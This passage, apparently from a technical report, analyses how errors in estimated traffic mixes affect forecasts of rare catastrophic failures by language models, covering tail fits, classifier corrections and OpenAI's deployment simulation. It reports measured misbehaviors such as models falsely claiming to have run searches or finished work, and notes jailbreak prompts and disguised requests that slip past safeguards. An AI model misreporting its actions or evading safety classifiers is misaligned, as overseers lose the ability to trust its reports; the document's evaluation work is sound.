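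The same difference between absolute and relative changes appears in ordinary programs. In *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova (2003) modelled how control passes between a program's components and calculated upper bounds on how far each component's usage could shift. They compared occasional and heavy buyers on a shopping site. The bound on the relative change in usage for the payment component, which occasional buyers rarely reach, was about ten times the bound for adding an item to the cart and roughly 1,000 times the bounds for browsing and searching. These bounds concern usage, not failures, but the researchers point out that rarely executed components usually handle critical functions such as error recovery, where a failure matters most.

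### The break-even weight

Doubling D's weight multiplies $\theta$ by 1.9, and raising it from 0.00001 to 0.0001 multiplies $\theta$ by 9. If D received no traffic, $\theta$ would fall by 89%, to $1.18 \times 10^{-8}$. Overestimating D's weight can therefore make the estimated total at most about 9.5 times too high, but underestimating it can make the total thousands of times too low.

A developer who has set a tolerance $\tau$ for the aggregate rate can turn the calculation around and ask how large D's weight would have to be to reach it. With the extra traffic again coming from A, the break-even weight is

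$$w_D^{*} = w_D + \frac{\tau - \theta}{p_D - p_A}.$$

For a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the break-even weight is $9.9 \times 10^{-5}$, or 9.9 times the estimate. The developer then needs to know only whether D could plausibly make up more than about one request in 10,000, which is easier than determining D's weight precisely. This is still not trivial, since a sample of 100,000 requests would contain only about ten from D even at the break-even weight.

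The break-even weight is accurate only if the failure rate used to calculate it is accurate. If D's true failure rate were 2% instead of 1%, the total would reach the tolerance at a weight of $4.9 \times 10^{-5}$, about five times the estimated weight. The calculation also increases only one weight, but smaller errors in several weights could together bring the total to the tolerance.

Lowering D's failure rate makes $\theta$ less sensitive to D's weight, whereas better traffic data only narrows the range of weights the developer has to consider. If better training or filtering cut that rate to one in 10,000, the break-even weight would rise to about 1% of traffic, nearly 1,000 times the estimated weight. A tenfold weight error would then raise $\theta$ by only about 70%, from a much lower starting point.

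### Errors in one-in-n levels

Now suppose that each request has a severity score, and the heaviest stratum has a Pareto tail, $S_k(t) = (t/c)^{-1/\xi}$ for scores above some minimum $c$. Its contribution to the overall exceedance probability is $w_k (t/c)^{-1/\xi}$, which is linear in the weight. Setting this equal to $1/n$ gives the level that the stratum alone would produce:

$$Q = c\,(n w_k)^{\xi}.$$

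Multiplying the heaviest stratum's weight by $r$ multiplies the forecast worst loss by $r^{\xi}$, where $\xi$ is the tail index. A tenfold weight error therefore multiplies the worst loss by 1.6 if the tail index is 0.2, by 3.2 if it is 0.5, by 10 if it is 1, and by 32 if it is 1.5. For any tail index, the same error multiplies the expected number of requests above a fixed threshold by ten. A forecast of the worst loss can therefore look fairly robust to the weights even when a forecast of how many losses will exceed $1 million is not.

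These factors apply only when the heaviest stratum determines the level. In the earlier dollar-damage example, multiplying the rare stratum's weight by ten raises the one-in-$n$ level for a billion requests from about $10,000 to about $100,000. For a million requests, the level rises only from $103 to $147, because ordinary traffic still accounts for much of the tail. So a developer who tests the effect of a weight error at a small scale could badly underestimate its effect on a larger deployment.

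Elicitation probabilities cannot exceed 1, so they do not have Pareto tails. The Gumbel-tail forecast uses a straight line, and a tenfold weight error moves the forecast score by $\ln 10$ divided by the steepness of that line, or 0.46 for a slope of −5. The effect of this shift on the probability depends on the original forecast. A forecast of 6% becomes 17%, but a forecast of one in a million becomes about 1.6 in 10,000, which is about 160 times as high.

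### Expected severity when the tail index is near 1

A developer may care about the average damage per request as well as the worst case. The mean of the Pareto distribution is $c/(1-\xi)$ when $\xi$ is below 1, so the stratum contributes

$$\frac{w_k\, c}{1-\xi}$$

to the average over all traffic. This is also linear in the weight, but the multiplier grows without limit as $\xi$ approaches 1. It is $2c$ at an index of 0.5, $10c$ at 0.9 and $100c$ at 0.99. At 1 or above, the mean is infinite, and any positive weight makes the expected damage of the whole deployment infinite.

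Losses are finite, so a real calculation needs a cap. Suppose an agent in the dollar-damage example cannot lose more than $1 million on one request, and count only the damage beyond the first $1,000. Ordinary traffic then contributes an expected $0.50 per million requests, and the rare stratum, whose tail index is 1, contributes about $69. Raising the stratum's weight tenfold raises its contribution to $690. At the original weight, raising the cap to $1 billion only doubles the contribution, to $138, because at an index of 1 the expected damage grows with the logarithm of the cap.

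With an index of 1.5, the same change in the cap would multiply the stratum's contribution by 11. The developer would then need to know the largest possible loss about as accurately as the weight. Test data would help little, because a few hundred test requests will usually miss the rare losses that make up most of the mean.

### Weight error compared with tail-fit error

The fitted tail can be wrong as well. Statisticians usually model scores above a high threshold with the generalized Pareto distribution, which has a tail index $\xi$ and a scale $\sigma$. Among requests that pass the threshold, the probability of exceeding it by more than $x$ scale units is

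$$(1 + \xi x)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The table compares an index of 0.2 with an index of 0.3, holding the scale fixed.

| Scale units above the threshold | Exceedance probability, $\xi = 0.2$ | Exceedance probability, $\xi = 0.3$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.0041 | 0.0098 | 2.4 |
| 100 | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.07 \times 10^{-5}$ | 44 |
| 1,000 | $3.0 \times 10^{-12}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1,800 |

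A tenfold weight error would multiply the stratum's exceedance probability by ten in every row. An error of 0.1 in the tail index has a smaller effect up to about 36 scale units and a larger effect beyond that.

An error of 0.1 in $\xi$ is common. The large-sample standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of $\xi$ is $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of scores above the threshold. With $\xi = 0.2$ and 100 such scores, it is 0.12. The table somewhat overstates the effect of such an error, because errors in $\xi$ and the scale tend to offset each other. When the estimate of $\xi$ is 0.1 too high, the scale estimate is usually about 8% too low, which reduces the factor of 44 to about 33.

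Whether an error in a stratum's weight matters more than an error in its failure rate depends mainly on how far the forecast extrapolates. If failure is a yes-or-no outcome and the tester has seen it happen, the tester can estimate the failure rate directly, without fitting a tail. Ten failures in 1,000 prompts from D give an estimated failure rate with a standard error of about 32% of the estimate. D's weight might easily be wrong several-fold, so it is the bigger problem in this case.

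For stratum A, an error in the tail fit matters far more than an error in the weight. The weight of 0.9 can be at most 11% too low, but the tester has tried only 1,000 requests from A and must extrapolate to the 900 million that a billion requests would include. If the scores in A followed a generalized Pareto distribution starting at zero, changing the index from 0.2 to 0.3 would multiply A's level at 900 million requests by 5.3, whereas raising the weight to 1 would increase that level by only 2%.

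D falls between these cases when its score is a severity. If its scores followed the same distribution, then at its expected 10,000 requests, the change in the index would multiply D's level by 1.9 and a tenfold weight error would multiply it by 1.7. Because both effects are similar in size, neither more testing nor better traffic data would be enough alone.

### Software experiments with wrong operational profiles

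Software engineers have studied this problem by calculating reliability with a deliberately wrong operational profile, their name for the deployment mix. Most of their experiments use reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failures that testers find and fix, then extrapolate it to predict how often the software will fail later.

In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego used randomly generated flow graphs in place of real programs. They introduced errors into the operational profile and computed reliability with the standard Musa-Okumoto and Goel-Okumoto models and with a version of each that also accounted for test coverage. According to the study's abstract, the error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile, although Pietrantuono and colleagues describe the growth as linear in their summary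 of the study.

Although $\theta$ is linear in the weights, the growth is nonlinear, likely because the profile affects a growth model in two ways. It determines how often each remaining fault causes a failure and which faults the testers find and remove. The formula for $\Delta\theta$ covers only the first effect because it takes the failure rates as given.

Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, found more reassuringly that errors in the profile did not heavily affect the accuracy of the models' predictions. They applied several growth models to one software system whose faults they already knew, so they could compare each prediction with the actual improvement in reliability, and they repeated the comparison with various profiles. They also found that the size of the effect depended on how accurately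 the system had been tested.

Neither abstract gives the size of the profile errors, so the two results do not show how much the estimate changes per unit of profile error. However, according to Pietrantuono and colleagues, the reliability engineer John Musa found that in 99.4% of the configurations he studied, the error in the estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the occurrence probability.

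Musa's figure is roughly what the share formula predicts for a program whose failures are spread over many operations. In relative terms, the estimate's error is less than a fifth of the weight's error whenever the operation causes less than a fifth of all failures. Strata A, B and C would pass that test. D would fail it, because it causes 89% of failures and nearly all of its weight error reaches the total. Passing results for most strata therefore don't rule out a serious problem in the stratum that causes most of the failures.

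Field experience is also less reassuring. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in beta testing differed from expectations, and attributes the gap to differences in the operational profile. Pietrantuono and colleagues call the early sensitivity studies "quite contradictory" and attribute the disagreement to differences in the models and programs.

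The strongest software evidence for concern comes from *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002). Bishop starts from a bound that applies when testers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault that fails with probability $\lambda$ per run survives $T$ runs with probability $(1-\lambda)^T$, so the chance that it survives and then fails on the next run is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^T$. This is less than $1/(eT)$ for every $\lambda$. If a piece of code runs more often in operation than it did in testing, Bishop multiplies the bound for faults in that code by the ratio of its operational rate to its testing rate.

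He illustrates this with a program with a main section and two branches of equal length. Test runs take one branch 99% of the time and the other 1%. If real users take each branch half the time, the bound for the whole program rises by a factor of 17.2, and nearly all of the increase comes from the rarely tested branch.

Bishop then tried the method on two real programs. The first decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When it was tested with inputs clustered around central values, operating it with evenly spread inputs multiplied the bound by about 115, and operating it with inputs concentrated at the extremes multiplied it by 346. When the test inputs were spread evenly, neither of the other two input patterns raised the bound by more than 21%. The second program analyses antenna arrays for the European Space Agency. Switching between two profiles multiplied its bound by 1.1 in one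 direction and 3.8 in the other.

These factors apply to a worst-case bound, so the actual failure rate may not rise as much. Bishop checked the theory against measured failure rates for 12 known faults in the reactor program. He calculated that switching from clustered to evenly spread inputs would greatly increase the expected failure probability, but that it would stay within the rescaled bound.

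Even so, experiments on ordinary software may understate the problem for language models, partly because the failure rates in the invented deployment are so far apart, with D's ten million times A's. A program with minor bugs throughout might instead fail on one in 1,000 requests in D and one in 10,000 of all others. Raising D's weight tenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, would then increase the total by less than 0.1%, compared with a ninefold rise in the invented deployment. An experiment on such a program would correctly show that the profile hardly matters, but the result would not carry over to a model that fails almost exclusively on one rare kind of request.

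Debugging also limits how much any one fault can contribute. Bishop's bound holds because testers remove a fault the first time it causes a failure, so one that does so once in 100 runs is very unlikely to survive 1,000 tests. Bishop's remedy, heavier testing of rarely used code, works because testers repair the faults they find. With a language model, a tester who sees ten failures in 1,000 prompts from D has measured the failure rate but hasn't lowered it. Oversampling D improves the estimate of $p_D$, but $\theta$ stays just as sensitive to D's weight unless the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

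People who use an accounting program may learn to avoid the inputs that crash it, whereas attackers reuse and share inputs that make an AI model fail. The heaviest stratum's weight is therefore the most likely to rise after release. An estimate of that weight from earlier traffic will tend to be too low, and an error in it changes the total more than the same error in any other weight.

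## Measuring the deployment mix and its changes

Developers usually estimate the weights by sampling logged requests and having a language model sort them into strata. A new model has no logs before its release, so the requests must come from an earlier model, a beta test or a public collection of chats. Each of these sources leaves out some users, often those who send requests in the stratum with the largest weight.

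### Where the weights come from

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, picked one message from each, and had a language model assign it to one of 24 categories, such as translation or computer programming. The model also read up to ten earlier messages, since a message like "10 more" is unclear by itself. To protect privacy, no person read the messages, so the researchers checked the classifier by comparing its labels with human labels on public chats from WildChat.

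Their sample leaves out business accounts, logged-out users, people who gave their age as under 18, and people who had opted out of OpenAI training on their messages. It also leaves out deleted conversations and accounts that OpenAI had banned or deactivated. These last omissions probably matter little for a study of everyday use, but they could matter a great deal for stratum D, the dangerous one, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent is more likely than most users to delete the conversation or lose the account.

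Suppose the excluded traffic makes up a share $e$ of the total, and D is $r$ times as common there as in the rest. D's true weight is then $1 + e(r-1)$ times its measured weight. If banned accounts sent 1% of all requests and D was 100 times as common among them, the true weight would be about twice the measured weight.

Sampling one message per conversation can also hide D. Unless the analyst weights by conversation length, a message in a 40-message conversation is one-fortieth as likely to be selected as a message sent alone. This can undersample attempts to wear down a model's safeguards, which are often long.

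Logs from an earlier model also contain few requests for things that model couldn't do, because people rarely ask for what they know a model can't provide. In the ChatGPT data, requests involving images and other media rose from 2% of messages in July 2024 to just over 7% a year later, with a large spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released image-generation features. A developer who used the July 2024 logs to set the weight for these requests would have underestimated their share a year later by a factor of more than three.

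A beta test of the new model avoids this problem, but it is small. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that rate, ten thousand beta testers would send about 260,000 messages a week, and fewer than three would come from D even if the testers behaved like the public. They may well behave differently, because they know that the developer is watching.

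Outside researchers usually have to rely on public chats. WildChat collected its chats in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their anonymized transcripts released. Some people will have withheld dangerous or embarrassing requests because the dataset would be public. Others may have used the free service for requests they would not make from their own accounts. It is hard to say which effect is larger for a stratum as rare as D.

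### How many requests to sort

Suppose that the logs are representative and the sorting is perfect. The developer draws a traffic sample of $M$ requests at random, finds $M_k$ of them in stratum $k$, and estimates each weight as $M_k/M$. If the stratum failure rates are known, the estimated total is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{M_k}{M}\, p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{k(i)},$$

where $k(i)$ is the stratum of the $i$-th request. The right-hand side is an ordinary average of $M$ independent numbers, each equal to $p_k$ with probability $w_k$. Such a number has mean $\theta$ and mean square $\sum_k w_k p_k^2$, so

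$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sum_k w_k p_k^2 - \theta^2}{M}.$$

In the four-stratum example, the sum is $10^{-9}$, nearly all of it from D, and $\theta^2$ is negligible. The standard error is therefore about $3.2 \times 10^{-5}/\sqrt{M}$. To reduce this to 10% of $\theta$, the developer has to sort about 8 million requests, of which about 80 would come from D. A count of 80 is typically off by about nine, or 11%. Because D accounts for 89% of the failures, the resulting error in the total is 10%.

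A developer who only recorded whether each request failed would need about 890 million requests for the same precision, because ordinary traffic produces a failure about once in nine million requests. Sorting is 112 times as efficient here because targeted testing has already established that requests from D fail one time in 100, so every request from D adds information, including the 99% that don't fail.

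The figure of 8 million requests applies if the developer draws requests one at a time. If the developer samples whole conversations, and each conversation with any requests from D has ten of them, the same precision takes about 80 million requests.

### Strata that do not appear in the sample

On average, a sample of 100,000 requests contains one from D. About 37% of such samples contain none, and the developer would then estimate $\theta$ at $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$, about nine times too low. Another 26% contain two or more, and the estimate would then be at least 1.9 times too high.

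The absence of D is only weak evidence that its weight is small. If the true weight is $w$, the chance that none of $M$ requests comes from D is $(1-w)^M$, which falls to 5% when $w$ is about $3/M$. So 100,000 requests with none from D show, with 95% confidence, only that D's weight is below about 0.00003. That is three times the true value, and it would put $\theta$ at $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$. (A full probability distribution for the weights describes this uncertainty better than a single bound does.)

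The bound is much looser for an untested stratum. If the model might fail on every request in the stratum, and none of 100,000 requests came from it, its contribution is bounded at 0.00003, about 270 times $\theta$. Lowering that bound to $\theta$ would take about 27 million requests.

There may also be kinds of request that nobody has thought to list. A classical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the total traffic share of unseen kinds at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by $M$. Suppose software sorts 100,000 requests into several thousand groups of similar requests, and 200 of these groups have only one member. Then about 0.2% of traffic belongs to groups missing from the sample. This is 200 times D's weight, and the estimate does not measure how often the model would fail on those requests.

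### Classifier errors in a rare stratum

Nobody can sort millions of requests by hand, and an automatic classifier makes mistakes. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of D's requests that it flags as belonging to D. Let $f$ be its false-positive rate, the share of all other requests that it wrongly flags, which is 1 minus its specificity. If D's true weight is $w$, the share of traffic that the classifier flags is

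$$q = s\,w + f\,(1-w).$$

Even a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9999 greatly overestimates D's share of traffic when the true share is 0.00001. It flags 0.000009 of traffic correctly and 0.0001 incorrectly, so the observed share is 0.000109, about 11 times the true share. Only one flagged request in 12 belongs to D. A developer who used the observed share as D's weight would overestimate $\theta$ almost tenfold.

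Solving the equation for $w$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$w = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

With the right values, the correction recovers 0.00001. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate $f$ can change the result greatly. If the true rate is 0.0001 and the developer uses 0.00009, the corrected weight is twice the true one. If the developer uses 0.00011, it is negative. An error of 0.000001 in $f$ changes the weight by 11%, so the developer has to know $f$ to roughly that accuracy. Measuring it that well would take about 100 million requests already known not to belong to D. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. Using 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the corrected weight by about an eighth.

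Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, study the same correction when a language model judges whether responses are failures. They point out that the correction is sensitive to noise in the judge's estimated error rates when there are few human labels. They instead estimate the failure rate and both error rates together, keeping each error rate within a 75% credible interval based on the human labels. A stratified version reduced the mean squared error by up to roughly 30% compared with the best alternative they tried.

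That would not fix the estimate of D's weight. If people checked 10,000 harmless requests and found that the classifier had wrongly flagged one, the interval for its false-positive rate would run from about 0.00006 to 0.00036, a width 30 times D's share of traffic. Shen and colleagues also divided their data into strata of about equal size, so none was rare.

A more promising approach is to have people check the requests that the classifier flags. Out of 8 million requests, it would flag about 870, and reviewers would confirm about 72. Dividing 72 by the classifier's sensitivity of 0.9 gives 80, the correct number. The estimate no longer depends on the false-positive rate, but reviewers have to read users' messages, which Chatterji and colleagues designed their study to avoid.

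The developer still needs to know the classifier's sensitivity but cannot measure it with random checks, because only about one in a million of the requests that the classifier does not flag belongs to D. Developers usually run the classifier on attack prompts written by testers instead. However, users who disguise a request to get past the model's safeguards may also get it past the classifier, so the requests the classifier misses could be the ones on which the model fails most often.

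A developer can avoid the correction by defining the strata by the classifier's output. The flagged stratum then has a weight of exactly $q$, but most of its requests are harmless, so its failure rate is about 0.0008 instead of 0.01. The test prompts therefore have to come from flagged traffic too. Multiplying $q$ by a 1% failure rate measured on clear-cut weapons prompts would again give an answer ten times too high.

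OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for categories that are almost as hard to measure. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

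OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post gives no error rates for OpenAI's classifiers. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce the whole 0.01% figure even if no user had shown signs of psychosis or mania.

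These figures cannot be used directly as weights, because some messages count in more than one category and strata must not overlap. The weights must also use the same unit as the failure rate. A developer who multiplied a failure rate per message by the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania, instead of the share of messages, would overstate the total sevenfold.

### How published shares have moved

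OpenAI and Anthropic both publish regular figures on common kinds of request. In its March report on the use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February 2026 with data from the previous November. The table shows these results beside those of Chatterji and colleagues.

| Service and kind of use | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, writing | 36% (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
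| ChatGPT, seeking information | 14% (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
| ChatGPT, technical help | 12% (July 2024) | about 5% (July 2025) |
| ChatGPT, anything unrelated to work | 53% (June 2024) | 73% (June 2025) |
| Claude.ai, coursework | 19% (November 2025) | 12% (February 2026) |
| Claude.ai, personal use | 35% (November 2025) | 42% (February 2026) |

The work-related share of consumer ChatGPT messages continued to fall steadily up to December 2025, according to OpenAI data from 100,000 conversations reported in Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI found that the balance between work and non-work use was still in line with past trends in the first quarter of 2026.

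These shifts have several causes, and some have little to do with what people want from AI. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the decline in work-related messages mainly to existing users changing their habits, and secondarily to new users. Anthropic explains part of the fall in coursework by winter holidays, and mentions that more casual users began arriving around February. Coding requests are also moving from Claude.ai to the company's developer interface, where Claude Code, its programming agent, splits a job into many smaller requests. This move changes the mix on both services, although the users may be doing the same work as before.

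A category's share of traffic can also fall while its number of requests grows. Work-related messages on ChatGPT fell from 47% to 27% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025, but rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. If the model's failure rate on these messages had stayed the same, the number of failures on them would have more than tripled.

Short samples can badly misestimate how common seasonal uses are. Anthropic's earlier reports each used seven days of traffic. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) switched to continuous sampling and found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A developer who sampled only that week in April would have greatly overestimated the share of tax requests in the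 year's traffic.

The mix also varies by country. OpenAI reports that images and other media account for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide in 2026, but more than 10% in countries including Brazil and Colombia. Weights measured in one set of countries may therefore be wrong after a launch in another.

Even the larger of these shifts may hardly matter for a catastrophic failure. If 12% of traffic, the amount by which writing declined, moved from stratum A to stratum B in the invented deployment, $\theta$ would rise by only 11%. None of the 24 categories in the ChatGPT study separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, and the smallest shares it reports are around 0.4%, or 400 times D's weight. OpenAI has updated its public series, Signals, through September 2026, but an outsider cannot get D's weight from it because it includes only aggregated, delayed data on consumer accounts, with privacy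 protections such as differential privacy, which typically adds random noise.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer with access to logs can sample traffic directly instead of estimating the weights. In July 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI reported on the kind of replay behind the GPT-5.5 harassment estimate. They sample user turns uniformly from recent traffic, discard everything that came after each one, and have a candidate model write the next response. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and a second language model counts how often each known kind occurs, using a fixed prompt for each. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic to check the predictions.

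Since the sampled turns arrive in their natural proportions, the share of bad responses estimates $\sum_k w_k p_k$, where $w_k$ are the old model's weights and $p_k$ are the new model's failure rates. This doesn't require defining any strata. The estimate is still wrong if the mix changes between the two deployments, and the study measures how much that change affects it.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, including harassment, extremism, lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. They used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with a file attached, and traffic from employees, Enterprise customers, developers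 using the API and the coding agent Codex. Temporary Chats are an obvious choice for someone who wants to hide a request, so D may again be more common in the excluded conversations.

The simulation predicted the direction of change well, but it was less good at predicting the size of the rates. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's sets of deliberately difficult prompts. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a forecast that repeated the previous model's rate, but its average score was no better. It did better in categories that changed substantially, beating that forecast in eight of 11.

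The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. Any difference between that result and the model's real failure rate must come from the test environment, since the model and the traffic are the same. For example, search tools may have behaved differently in the simulation. The effect of the traffic is the difference between GPT-5.4's simulated failure rates on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the 21-fold miss. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

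This is the closest thing in the published evidence to a measurement of how far changes in the mix can move a failure rate. The model and environment are fixed in the second comparison, so the ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{\sum_k w'_k\, p_k}{\sum_k w_k\, p_k},$$

with $w_k$ for the old weights and $w'_k$ for the new ones, provided the failure rates within each stratum stay the same. If nearly all cases of a given misbehavior come from one stratum, this is roughly the factor by which that stratum's weight changed. The conversations with GPT-5.2 date from December 2025 and January 2026, and those with GPT-5.4 from the middle of March, so the relevant weights may have changed by up to about 2.5-fold in a couple of months. A change of that size in D would raise $\theta$ by a factor of 2.3 in the invented deployment. D's weight would still be well below the roughly tenfold increase needed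 to bring $\theta$ to one in a million.

The figure of 2.5 is not a reliable safety margin for D, for several reasons. The 20 categories are kinds of misbehavior, and each may include many strata whose changes partly cancel. The conversations contain earlier replies from the old model as well as users' messages, so the two sets differ for reasons other than the mix. Chance also affects the results, because 200,000 conversations, about the number from GPT-5.2's deployment, would yield only about two cases of something that happens once in 100,000 turns. Most importantly, these misbehaviors are much more common than catastrophic failures. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 turns, and even the lowest is about 200 times $\theta$ in the invented deployment.

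The mix can also shift while one model is deployed. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the earlier models and found that the median variation within a deployment was greater than the median change from one deployment to the next, though the largest changes occurred between deployments. OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during these periods, so changes in traffic explain only part of the variation. The researchers had sampled from long periods to cover seasonal patterns, but concluded afterwards that the most recent traffic might have been a better guide.

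Much older traffic was still fairly informative. The researchers ran the simulation on 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models, and the predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. So using chats that were two or three years old and from different users increased the average error by only about 40%. Both figures include errors from the test environment, which may obscure some of the difference between the datasets. They are also averages over fairly common misbehaviors, and the error for one rare category could be much larger.

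The method can easily miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is just under 10%. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause misbehavior and correcting for this afterwards, but the correction would again require knowing the weights.

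Their search for new kinds of misbehavior shows how high the threshold for detection can be. They assumed their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could be 95% confident of catching every new kind that occurred more often than about 2.9 times in 100,000. The audit found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's traffic, but a new catastrophic failure could have been 250 times as frequent as all the failures in the invented deployment combined and still have fallen just below that threshold.

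Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. The model was given the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. Another model could tell real sessions from simulated ones only about half the time, no better than guessing. This method simulates the agent's environment, but the requests still come from the employees' past work. A new tool might lead users to hand over different tasks, and the researchers caution that their results do not show robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

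### Users who look for failures

A replayed conversation cannot show how users would have reacted to the new model's answer. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss how users adapt, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their predictions in early tests. This omission may matter little for ordinary misbehavior, but when some users want the failure, their reaction could determine most of the total number of failures.

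Suppose someone posts a prompt that gets weapons instructions nine times out of ten. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users tries it ten times in a week, they send 70,000 of that week's 18 billion messages. With the invented weights and failure rates, these messages would increase D's weight by only 39%, but they would make $\theta$ 32 times as large because they would also raise D's failure rate.

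Routine sampling would probably miss the attack, because a random sample of 100,000 messages from that week would have a 68% chance of containing no attempts. Running the classifier on all traffic would be better. With the error rates assumed earlier, it would normally flag almost 2 million messages a week. The attack would add 63,000, or about 3%, which is far more than chance variation in a count of this size.

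The comparison works only if the number of false positives stays steady, which depends on the rest of the mix. For instance, harmless chemistry homework might trigger a weapons classifier. If half the false positives came from coursework, and coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, as it did on Claude.ai, total flags would fall by about 17%. A 3% increase would be easy to miss during such a drop.

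Persistent users create a different problem, because the number of requests they send depends on how often the model fails. In the invented deployment, D's 10,000 requests per billion could come from 100 people who each keep trying until the model fails. At a failure rate of 1%, each needs 100 attempts on average. If the developer halves the failure rate, each needs 200, so D's weight doubles and D still produces 100 failures per billion requests. A forecast that combined the new failure rate with the old weight would wrongly predict half as many failures.

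Most people eventually give up. Among users who stop after 20 attempts, halving the failure rate per attempt from 1% to 0.5% reduces the share who succeed from 18% to about 10%, close to the halving that fixed weights would predict. Among users willing to try 500 times, the share falls only from 99% to 92%. For the most determined users, a developer therefore needs to know how many people are trying and how long they persist, which a sample of individual requests doesn't show.

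## Carrying uncertainty in weights and rates into the total

A developer estimates stratum D's contribution to $\theta$ by multiplying its weight, estimated from a traffic sample, by its failure rate, estimated from test prompts. Both estimates have sampling error. A variance formula shows how the errors combine, and a simulation gives a range for the total.

### The variance of the total

Treat each weight $w_k$ and each rate $p_k$ as a random variable whose spread represents the developer's uncertainty. Assume that the weights are independent of the rates and that the rates are independent of one another. For any fixed set of weights, the total has mean $\sum_k w_k \bar p_k$, where $\bar p_k$ is the mean of $p_k$, and variance $\sum_k w_k^2 \operatorname{Var}(p_k)$. By the law of total variance, the overall variance is the variance of that mean plus the average of that variance:

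$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta) = \bar p^{\top} \operatorname{Cov}(w)\, \bar p + \sum_{k=1}^{K} E[w_k^2]\, \operatorname{Var}(p_k).$$

Here $\bar p$ is the column of mean rates, and $\operatorname{Cov}(w)$ is the matrix of the weights' variances and covariances.

The matrix term is the variance that would remain if the developer knew every failure rate. It is zero when all strata have the same mean rate, because moving traffic between them then does not change the total. For weights from a random traffic sample, it is almost exactly the sampling variance derived earlier for known rates.

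The sum is the part due to uncertain rates. Since $E[w_k^2] = E[w_k]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(w_k)$, each term includes the product $\operatorname{Var}(w_k)\operatorname{Var}(p_k)$, which accounts for the weight and the rate being wrong at the same time.

The formula becomes very simple for one rare stratum. Suppose the traffic sample contains $m$ requests from it, and its test prompts produce $r$ failures. The relative variance (the variance divided by the squared mean) is about $1/m$ for the weight and $1/r$ for the rate. For the stratum's contribution to $\theta$, it is about

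$$\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{mr}.$$

The smaller of the two counts therefore limits the precision, however large the other is.

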